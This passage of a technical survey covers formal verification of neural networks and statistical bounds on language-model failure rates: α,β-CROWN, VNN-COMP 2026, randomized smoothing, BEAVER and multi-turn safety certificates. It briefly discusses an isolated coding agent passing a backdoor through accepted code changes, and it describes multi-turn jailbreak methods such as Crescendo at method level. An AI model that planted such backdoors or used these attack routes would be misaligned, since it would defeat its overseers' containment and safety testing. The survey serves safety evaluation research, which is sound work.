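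### What leaves by the permitted route

Even a perfectly isolated agent must release some information to be useful. Chong and colleagues prove confidentiality "up to permitted declassification flows", which let a virtual machine release some information on purpose. The theorem limits which routes information can take, but not what a recipient does with it.

Suppose a coding agent runs in a virtual machine with no network and a single output, a folder of proposed changes to a company's software. If an engineer accepts a change that contains a backdoor, the company's servers will run it outside the virtual machine, with their own permissions. This can happen even when the hypervisor isolates the virtual machine correctly. An upload limit would not prevent it either, because a backdoor can be one line long.

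When the recipient is a program, the company can require a proof that the new code meets a specification, or run the code in another isolated environment. That environment also needs an output, so the company eventually has to rely on the code itself. When the recipient is a person, a hypervisor can't separate good advice from bad any better than the action boundary can.

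## Proving properties of a neural network itself

A proof about a neural network's outputs could cover what the software around the network has to let through. A program called a verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have, then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. It finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in the set whose output violates the property), or runs out of time without an answer.

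A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. One property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For networks that classify images, the usual property is *local robustness*, which means that changing each pixel value of a given image by at most ε never changes the class the network assigns.

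### Passing a set of inputs through the layers

A simple network alternates weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A verifier can't try every input, so it replaces each number with an interval guaranteed to contain it. Weighted sums are easy to handle this way. To find the upper bound of a sum, the verifier uses the upper end of each input's interval if its weight is positive and the lower end if its weight is negative. It does the reverse to find the lower bound.

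Take the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and let x be anything in [−1, 1].

1. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
2. −x also lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1].
3. The sum y therefore lies in [0, 2].

This network computes the absolute value of x, so y lies in [0, 1]. The interval [0, 2] is sound but loose. For y to be 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but interval arithmetic does not track that both terms depend on the same x. If the property is y ≤ 1.5, the verifier cannot prove it from this interval, even though no counterexample exists.

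Splitting the inputs at zero solves the problem. For x in [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

The split works because within each half, each ReLU either always passes its input on or always returns zero. A neuron is undecided if its input interval contains both positive and negative numbers, and k undecided neurons produce up to 2ᵏ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Many combinations never occur (in the example, the two neurons are never both active), but the verifier still has to rule them out. Because the problem is NP-complete, no known method does this quickly for every network.

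Loose intervals also get looser with depth, because each layer starts from the excess width of the one before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured this in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* by using interval arithmetic for some of the inner layers of small networks and a tighter method for the rest. With two layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds hardly changed. With four layers they were off by up to 5.6, and with six by up to 792. All of these bounds were sound, but one that is off by 792 is unlikely to prove anything.

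### Linear bounds, then branching

A tighter method bounds each undecided neuron by straight lines. If the neuron's input x lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

*λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any λ between 0 and 1.*

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1. The upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). Their x terms cancel and they add up to 1, so y ≤ 1 without any splitting. If both neurons use the same λ, the lower lines are λx and −λx, which add up to 0. But with λ = 1 for one neuron and 0 for the other, the lower bound would be −1, so the choice of slopes matters.

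Bounding each ReLU with lines doesn't always give the exact answer. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) and subtracts an identical copy of it. The result is always 0, but the method must bound the first copy from above and the second from below. On [−1, 1], the best upper bound it can get is (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2. Again, splitting the interval at zero gives the exact answer.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines the two ideas:

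1. It computes linear bounds on the output by working backwards from the last layer to the input.
2. It adjusts the slopes (the α in its name) to make the bounds as tight as possible.
3. If the bounds still don't prove the property, it picks an undecided neuron and makes two subproblems, one for each state of that neuron.
4. It bounds each subproblem, using extra parameters (the β) to take account of the chosen state, and drops every subproblem whose bounds prove the property.
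5. It splits the rest further, until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

This is called *branch and bound*. It can avoid most of the 2ᵏ cases because a good early bound settles all the cases below it. The computation also suits graphics processors, which can bound thousands of subproblems at once.

### Randomized smoothing

Another method needs no information about the layers, so it can handle much larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its standard form in 2019. They add random noise to every input value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and let the network classify many noisy copies of the input. The *smoothed* classifier returns the most common class. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the probability of that class and p₂ an upper bound on the probability of any other class. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every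 input within a distance of

*R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).*

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the probability of the top class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ) and raises that of another class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + d/σ). The formula for R gives the distance d at which these two probabilities are equal.

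If σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, then R is about 1.16. For an image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, this covers an attacker who changes one value completely or every value by 0.003.

The guarantee has two weaknesses. First, it applies to the smoothed classifier, so users must run the network many times for each answer and accept some loss of accuracy from the noise. Second, we estimate p₁ from samples, so R is a confidence bound. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same class, p₁ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, R is 3.81σ, so a hundred times the computation extends the guarantee by only 55%.

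### What the 2026 competition proved

Developers of verifiers compare their tools every year on the same questions and equally expensive hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. α,β-CROWN won the main track. It found proofs for 1,982 of the 3,373 questions and counterexamples for another 1,182, or 94% in all, though almost a third of the questions were about sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters.

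| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice is right for given ranges of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rephrased sentences keep their class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | Plans stay close to physical limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
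| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | The car in the image is at the requested distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels don't alter the class | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have improved a lot. The ACAS Xu properties originally took between seconds and days each, and some runs never finished. Three tools now decide all 186 within about two minutes each.

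The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN decided every question about VGG-16, which is about 1,800 times as large as the larger vision transformer. Some of those questions allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves few neurons undecided. The transformers are harder for their size because of *attention*, the step in which a transformer weighs parts of its input against each other. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and bounds on such products are loose. For example, if x is in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] as the range of x times x, although the true range is [0, 1]. Several recent papers tighten these bounds. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, does so for the products, and *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) does so for the function that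 turns the products into weights.

The two vision transformers are also very simple, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The property allows each pixel value to change by 1/255, the smallest step in a normal image file.

The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. No result in the competition contradicts ACT's proofs, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 100%. ACT decided only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 questions, and the judges marked ten of its answers on other benchmarks incorrect. I would want independent confirmation before relying on its 200 transformer proofs.

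The judges also marked 94 of NeuralSAT's answers, 58 of nnenum's and one of α,β-CROWN's as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, even though its authors had Claude write it over two months. These verifiers mostly don't produce a proof that a small checker could confirm, so anyone relying on their results has to trust the whole verifier. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

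Language models are much larger than any of these networks. DeepSeek-V3 (2024) has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 (2025) has about a trillion, and anyone can download the parameters of both. Kimi K2 is roughly 7,000 times the size of VGG-16 and 13 million times the size of the larger vision transformer. The maintainer of the testing library Hypothesis argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Researchers are trying to extend verification to larger models. The NeuralSAT team's *ZonoGPT* (2026), for example, is aimed at large GPT models.

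### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Branch and bound uses no information about how a network solves its task. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of the algorithms that networks learn, and a good account of a network's algorithm could make a proof shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this idea on one-layer, attention-only transformers that find the largest of K numbers. The researchers trained 151 of these models and tried 102 ways of proving a lower bound on their accuracy.

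Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 63 and K is 4. The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and gives the exact accuracy. A successful model mostly attends to the largest number and copies it to the output, so a shorter proof can group the sequences that have the same largest number, runner-up and last number. That leaves at most 64³ groups, or 262,144, and the proof only has to find the worst case in each. The guaranteed accuracy is lower than the exact accuracy because most sequences in a group aren't as bad as its worst case.

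Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method as a test of explanations. A program takes the model's weights and a proposed explanation and computes an accuracy guarantee, which is weak if the explanation is wrong or vague.

The main difficulty is what the researchers call *structureless errors*. An explanation never fits the weights perfectly, and the differences look like random noise. A proof has to assume they all add up in the worst direction. If 100 such errors are each 0.01 in size with random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but the proof must allow for 1. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might estimate the typical case instead, which could give much tighter estimates but not sound bounds.

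Later work has also used small models. Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs took about a third as long as running every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful guarantee, which is good evidence that the method can distinguish between explanations. Yip and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a layer of ReLU neurons in models that learn modular addition, a component that the first study left out.

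A guarantee of average accuracy is also not enough for safety. A model that is right on at least 95% of inputs may fail on the rest, and an attacker would look for those inputs.

### Turning a learned algorithm into code

One can extract a network's algorithm as an ordinary program and prove that program correct, instead of proving something about the network itself. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) automated the extraction for recurrent networks, which read their input step by step and keep an internal state.

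For example, a network that adds two binary numbers one digit at a time, starting from the right, has to remember whether to carry a 1. Its internal state consists of many decimal numbers, but if the network has learned the task well, its states cluster around two points, one for "carry" and one for "no carry". The method replaces these points with the integers 1 and 0 and tabulates how the new state and the output depend on the current state and the next two digits. It then searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. The formula for the new carry gives 1 when at least two of the three bits (the two digits and the old carry) are 1. Finally, the method writes the formulas as Python code.

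Extracting code from a neural network worked for 32 of 62 simple tasks. GPT-4, which wrote code directly, solved 30 of the 62 but failed 13 of the tasks that extraction solved. Coding agents are now much better, so the comparison is out of date, but the result is still interesting because the code came from the network itself and not from examples written by people.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied only how a language model on the scale of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 closes quotation marks. He removed one type of layer, replaced the attention heads involved with short programs, and kept just three connections between the parts that mattered. A solver then checked four properties of this circuit on 1,280 prompts. One property is that the answer stays the same when the circuit's final internal state changes by up to 0.01.

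The solver is most useful where it covers every small change to the internal state, since anyone could check the answers to 1,280 prompts by running the model. Somani also reports that this method could not verify circuits found in the unmodified model, and concludes that "we must build the object we can verify". *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) suggests another route by relating transformers to state machines that mathematicians already understand well. None of this work extracts a whole language model as code. Much of the knowledge in a language model may not reduce to a short program, since a fact such as the capital of Peru has to be stored somewhere, whether in weights or in a table.

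### Obstacles at frontier scale

Size is the obstacle that more hardware would ease most directly. A trillion parameters take up two terabytes at two bytes each, and a verifier also needs memory for its bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the stored weights across two graphics processors and computed identical bounds with 34% to 39% less peak memory on wide networks. With branch and bound, however, the slope parameters took more memory than the weights, so splitting the weights isn't enough. In the worst case, each undecided neuron also doubles the number of subproblems, so doubling the hardware makes room for only one more undecided neuron.

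More computing power also helps with loose bounds because it allows more splitting, but better mathematics or different networks would help more. A developer can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. The competition included two networks trained this way for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that ordinary classifiers label correctly well over 95% of the time. The more accurate one labelled 85.4% of the images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 60.3%, even with 1,000 seconds per image and changes of at most 2/255. The other network, which was narrower, labelled 83.5% correctly and had proofs for 66.0%. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), every network has a close approximation on which simple interval arithmetic works well. The known way to build this approximation probably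 produces a network of exponential size.

Floating-point arithmetic can make a running network's outputs differ from those of the network in the proof. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, whereas 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, while many verifiers assume exact real numbers. A proof based on that assumption still holds on the real machine if its margin is larger than the rounding error, for example if the right class leads by 0.5 and rounding can shift the scores by at most 0.01. The speaker of *Formal Verification is Overrated* therefore goes too far in saying that the assumption makes the conclusions irrelevant. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, takes rounding into account when it runs on an ordinary processor.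 But the allowance for rounding grows with each layer, and large language models often run at 16 bits or fewer, which saves memory but increases rounding errors. Faster computers don't reduce these errors, although a developer could use extra computing power for more precise arithmetic.

Local robustness covers small changes to one image, but a user can send a language model any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, and no computer could try them all. A verifier can handle certain families of prompts together. For example, *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) seeks fairness guarantees that hold when words are replaced with synonyms. If each of 20 words has five options, such a guarantee would cover about 95 trillion sentences, but not other ways of phrasing the request.

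The sentence classifiers in the competition show another difficulty with text. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof is about a box that contains the numbers for a sentence and its rephrasings. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 61% of the boxes, but a counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it. The proofs also don't cover the language model, which is far larger than the classifier. More computing power would allow proofs about larger families of prompts, but someone would still have to decide which families matter.

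The lack of a formal definition of harm is the one obstacle that more computing power would not reduce. A verifier can only check a property it can calculate, such as "the score for class A exceeds every other score". Whether a chemistry answer is dangerous depends on who reads it and what they already know. A developer could use a second network's judgement as the definition, but the proof would then have to cover both networks. Some properties of a language model's output can be defined exactly, but the example in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that each token's probability lies between 0 and 1, has no bearing on whether the output is harmful.

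## Bounding how often a language model misbehaves

Verifiers can't yet handle large language models, and nobody has a complete formal definition of harm for verifiers to check. A developer can still choose a test for bad replies and measure how often a model fails it. The simplest way is to run the model many times and count the failures.

### What a clean record shows

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. A model that passes 10,000 runs may still fail 3 times in 10,000, and showing that p is at most one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure.

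If some runs fail, testers usually calculate a *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose x of n runs fail. The upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which x or more would. With no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end is about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because the interval allows for errors in both directions. A tester who wants only an upper limit can still use 3/n when no runs fail. A single failure in 10,000 runs raises that limit from 3 to 4.7 in 10,000.

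The tester has to choose n in advance and count every failure. A developer who repairs the model after a failure has a new model, so the count must start again.

Two papers from 1993 showed that this approach scales badly for safety-critical software. Butler and Finelli considered programs that may fail at most once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so testing even a thousand copies in parallel would take more than a century. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of building several versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates. The versions would have to fail independently, and confirming this by testing would take about as long as the test it was meant to replace. Likewise, showing that two filters both miss the same harmful request at most once in a million requests takes about three million requests.

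Littlewood and Strigini showed that if an observer starts with no particular opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. For separate runs, if all values of the failure probability p are equally plausible at the start, the chance that m more runs go well after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean runs, the chance that a million more would all go well is only about 1%. Stronger claims need evidence from outside the test, and that evidence must itself be justified.

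Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a run may take only seconds. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At a tenth of a cent per run, three billion runs would cost $3 million, which a large developer could afford. Judging the replies would be harder. A judge that wrongly flags one good reply in a million would produce 3,000 false alarms for someone to review.

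### Adding up the model's own probabilities

Anyone with access to a model's next-token probabilities can calculate with them directly instead of counting samples. BEAVER, the program by Wadhwa and colleagues that bounds the chance of a bad reply to one prompt, keeps a list of texts with their probabilities. At each step it takes the most likely text it hasn't processed. If the text is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once and replaces the text with all its possible continuations. If the text is a complete response, the oracle decides whether it is safe.

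Suppose a model controls a computer by writing commands, and the oracle rejects any response that contains "reboot". If the *tolerance* is 0.05, BEAVER stops when no remaining text has a probability above 0.05.

| Step | Likeliest remaining text | Probability | What BEAVER does | Bounds on a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing written yet) | 1.00 | Expands it: "ls" 0.64, "reboot" 0.27, other openings 0.09 in total | 0 to 1 |
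| 2 | "ls", unfinished | 0.64 | Expands it: ends here 0.60, continues 0.04 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "ls", finished | 0.60 | Classifies it as safe | 0.60 to 1 |
| 4 | "reboot", unfinished | 0.27 | Expands it: ends here 0.25, continues 0.02 | 0.60 to 1 |
| 5 | "reboot", finished | 0.25 | Classifies it as a violation | 0.60 to 0.75 |

If none of the other openings has a probability above 0.05, BEAVER stops here. It has found 0.60 of the probability safe and 0.25 in violation, leaving 0.15 unresolved. The lower bound counts the unresolved part as a violation and the upper bound counts it as safe, so the true chance of a safe response lies in [0.60, 0.75]. A developer who requires at least 0.9 can reject the prompt as risky, but these bounds don't establish whether it meets a requirement of 0.7.

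Once a text contains "reboot", no continuation can make it safe. With this kind of oracle, BEAVER can therefore reject the whole 0.27 of probability at once, which avoids a run of the model and lowers the upper bound to 0.73.

The bounds are sound regardless of the order in which BEAVER expands the texts, but the order affects how many times it must run the model. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no program that expands one text at a time can reach a given tolerance with fewer runs than BEAVER. To save memory, BEAVER drops very unlikely tokens and counts their probability as unresolved.

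### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on three tasks. In the first, the model had to complete a person's email address, and the oracle rejected any of 3,294 real addresses from leaked Enron emails. In the second, the model continued C or C++ code that stopped just before a line known to be insecure, and the oracle searched for insecure patterns. In the third, the model continued the start of an offensive sentence, and a classifier called Detoxify judged whether the result was toxic. Each task had 300 prompts, all with adversarial system prompts. "Risky" means the chance that the response violates the rule is proven to be more than 10%, and "safe" means it is proven to be at most 10%.

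| Model | Email addresses: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

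BEAVER settled most of the email prompts, where responses have at most 16 tokens. It did not settle 46% of the code prompts, even though those responses have at most 32 tokens, about the length of a sentence or two. It took about two minutes per prompt on the longer tasks.

A 10% chance of failure is far too high for most safety purposes, and a much lower one would be hard to prove with BEAVER. On insecure code with Qwen3-4B, the average gap between the bounds was 0.393 at a tolerance of 0.01, 0.247 at 0.001 and 0.153 at 0.0001. Each tenfold cut in the tolerance took about five times as many runs of the model, reaching about 6,100 per prompt at 0.0001. If both trends continued, a gap of 0.001 would take more than 100 billion runs per prompt. Drawing 3,000 samples of 32 tokens each takes at most 96,000 runs and, if none of them fails, gives a 95% confidence bound of 0.001.

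Harmless replies can be especially hard to certify, because a model can phrase a refusal in many different ways, each of them improbable. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request in 301 cases, but BEAVER could certify the answer as safe in only one of them.

The paper reports that BEAVER certifies up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling, but the sampler in that comparison also had to produce sound bounds, so it could count only the probability of the responses it had drawn. An ordinary tester with the same budget of 2,500 runs could draw 78 responses of 32 tokens. If all were safe, the tester could put the failure rate below 4% with 95% confidence, which would settle many of the open prompts. BEAVER's advantage over that tester is that its bounds cannot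 be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

The 300 prompts are a random sample, so a Clopper–Pearson interval extends the results to all prompts of the same kind. BEAVER found 54 toxicity prompts risky for Qwen3-4B, and the 95% interval for the share of all such prompts it would find risky is 13.8% to 22.8%. The paper's introduction gives a share of at least 42% for every task and model, but the detailed results support that only for email addresses. The lowest proven share is 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxic text.

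### Proving that a model can fail

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search only for harmful replies. They take 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to a prompt, average the model's internal activity over each group, and treat the difference between the averages as the direction of harm. Their program extends partial replies that are probable and whose activity points in this direction. Whenever the oracle rejects a text, the program adds that text's probability to a running total.

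That total is a sound lower bound on the chance of a harmful reply, even if the direction is useless. A poor direction only makes the program find fewer harmful replies, and each one it finds still has the probability that the model assigns to it.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed it to generate 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful replies and could show only that the rate of such replies was below about 5%. The search proved that the rate was at least 4 in ten million. For Microsoft's Phi-4, with a different wording, the proven minimum was only about 2 in 100 trillion. The search also found a harmful answer that began with the letters "IAA", an opening so rare that random sampling would probably never have produced it.

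This kind of bound can refute a claim of safety but never establish one. In the Llama experiment, the true rate could be anywhere between 4 in ten million and 5%, a range of five orders of magnitude. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. With the same budget, their version certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did for both models they tried. On toxic text with Gemma-3-12B, for example, it certified 20 prompts and BEAVER certified 47. The comparison comes from a competitor, but a method built for very rare failures is likely to do less well on common ones.

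### Certificates for conversations

An attacker can lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns, so Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) sample whole conversations in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*. Their system, C3LLM, links queries with similar meanings in a network and picks a random path through it, sometimes adding text designed to get around the model's safeguards. It then counts the conversations that produce a catastrophic response and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of such a response. Wang and colleagues report that the lower bound for DeepSeek-R1 exceeded 70% on cybercrime in one setting, and that Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier were safer than the other models tested.

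The 70% figure is strong evidence that DeepSeek-R1 was unsafe, because an attacker could use the same random procedure. A low figure would be much weaker evidence of safety, because attackers don't choose their questions at random.

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to bound the worst case instead. If a model stays safe in each turn with probability at least p, whatever has happened before and whatever the attacker does, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. The turns don't have to be independent, because p already covers the worst possible history. With p = 0.95, the guarantee falls to 60% after 10 turns and 8% after 50.

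Their framework, MTCR, improves on this by grouping similar states of a conversation. A model may be safer while a conversation stays within one group than when it moves to another, so the lowest figure need not apply to every turn. In their 20-turn example, the simple bound with p = 0.9 is 12%. If 17 turns stay within a group at 98% and three move between groups at 70%, the bound doubles to 24%. They also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary, because a system whose results are independent at every turn reaches pᵏ exactly.

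MTCR's guarantees are modest. Over five turns, it guaranteed that GPT-4o would stay safe at least 55% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least 51%. Over ten turns, those figures fell to 32% and 28%. The guarantee also covers only an attacker who changes up to five characters of a given message. Liu and colleagues tested the models against Crescendo, an attack that moves gradually from innocent questions to harmful ones, and both stayed safe more often than the bound required. GPT-4o stayed safe in 62% of the ten-turn attacks. But Crescendo uses entirely new messages, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and a better attack could succeed more often.

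"Certified" is too strong a word for these numbers, even against small edits. The theorem requires the worst case over every state a conversation can reach. Liu and colleagues found the groups in 500 harmless conversations, then estimated the worst case from 100 samples per group, which can easily miss the state in which the model is weakest.

### Withholding doubtful answers

If a model fails too often, a developer can withhold the answers that look least reliable. *Conformal risk control* is a way to choose which ones. The developer collects examples with known correct answers, gives each of the model's answers a confidence score, and looks for a score threshold above which the error rate stays below a target. This provides a confidence bound on the average error among the answers that users see.

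Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates when this is impossible. If a fraction μ of all answers is wrong and the target is α, the system must withhold at least

*(μ − α)/(1 − α)*

of its answers. Suppose 24 of 100 answers are wrong and the target is 10%. At best, the system withholds only wrong answers. If it withholds x of them, the error rate among the rest is (24 − x)/(100 − x), which reaches 10% at x = 15.6. No better statistics can lower this figure, and a real system has to withhold more because its scores also reject some correct answers.

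Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target on tasks such as answering factual questions and extracting names from text. The best of three methods certified 80 of them with targets of 20% error or less. For most of the rest, the models were wrong too often.

Stricter targets also need more data. One common method adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of examples above the threshold and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is false. With δ = 0.1, a margin of 0.001 requires about 1.5 million examples, even if the model makes no errors on them. A method that accounts for how much the errors vary would need only about 7,000 examples if the model made no errors.

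### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular bad behaviour. A query that fails once in 100,000 tries looks harmless if a tester runs it once, but its probability still contains information. The method has three steps:

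1. Measure the elicitation probabilities for a few hundred queries and keep the ten highest.
2. Fit a curve that relates the highest probability to the number of queries.
3. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected after release.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It assumes that the logarithm of the highest failure probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failure.

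The forecasts are useful, but they are not bounds. In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, which is more dangerous than being too high. The method also assumes that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers. The ten measurements behind the curve can change a lot from one test set to the next.

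Wu and Hilton's 2024 paper from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, addresses a narrower problem. It estimates how often random prompts make a small language model rank one particular token as the most likely to come next. Their best methods used *importance sampling*, which searches for prompts that produce the rare output and then corrects for how rarely such prompts occur. Suppose a trigger phrase appears in one prompt in a million and causes a failure 80% of the time. A tester can measure the 80% with a few hundred prompts that contain the phrase, then multiply by the phrase's frequency to get 8 failures in ten million prompts. If the search misses a second phrase that also triggers the failure, the estimate will be too low, and the tester can't detect the error from the data.

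### From the test to deployment

All the sampling methods assume that test inputs resemble real ones. If no kind of request is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most w times as high. With w = 100, the bound of 3 in 10,000 from a test of 10,000 runs with no failures rises to 3%. In practice, nobody knows w for a service that accepts any text. Kotte took thresholds set on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. In 14 of 16 cases, the error rate among the answers that passed the threshold was still above the target.

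An adversary makes w unlimited, because a request that never appeared in the test can become the only one the model receives. Adversaries can also repeat a request. If a prompt produces a harmful reply once in a thousand times, someone who sends it a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. A bound on the chance of harm per reply would still hold, but the operator would also need to bound the number of attempts.

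Sampling settings also affect the results. On insecure code with Qwen3-4B, a common setting that favours likely tokens changed BEAVER's verdict for 142 of the 300 prompts, mostly from open to safe. When the model always chose the most probable token, 85 prompts were risky instead of 103.

All of these figures also depend on the judge. If a judge misses one harmful reply in five at random, a tester can correct for this by dividing the bound by 0.8. But misses are rarely random, and a judge that never detects a certain kind of harm gives no information about how often it occurs. Judges also flag harmless replies. One of Nazeri and colleagues' oracles counted any reply that named Scapy, an ordinary Python package for network traffic, as help with hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi. The threshold for a violation also affects the results. In an earlier BEAVER test with 318 prompts, raising the toxicity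 score that counts as a violation from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201.

A judge that reads one reply at a time can also miss harm that builds up gradually. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe even though every exchange passes its check.

An agent has more chances to fail in a longer run. If it fails on at most 3 actions in 10,000, a run of 1,000 actions could have up to a 30% chance of containing a failure. To bound the failure rate of whole runs, a tester has to count each run as one trial, since 10,000 actions from ten long runs are not 10,000 independent trials.

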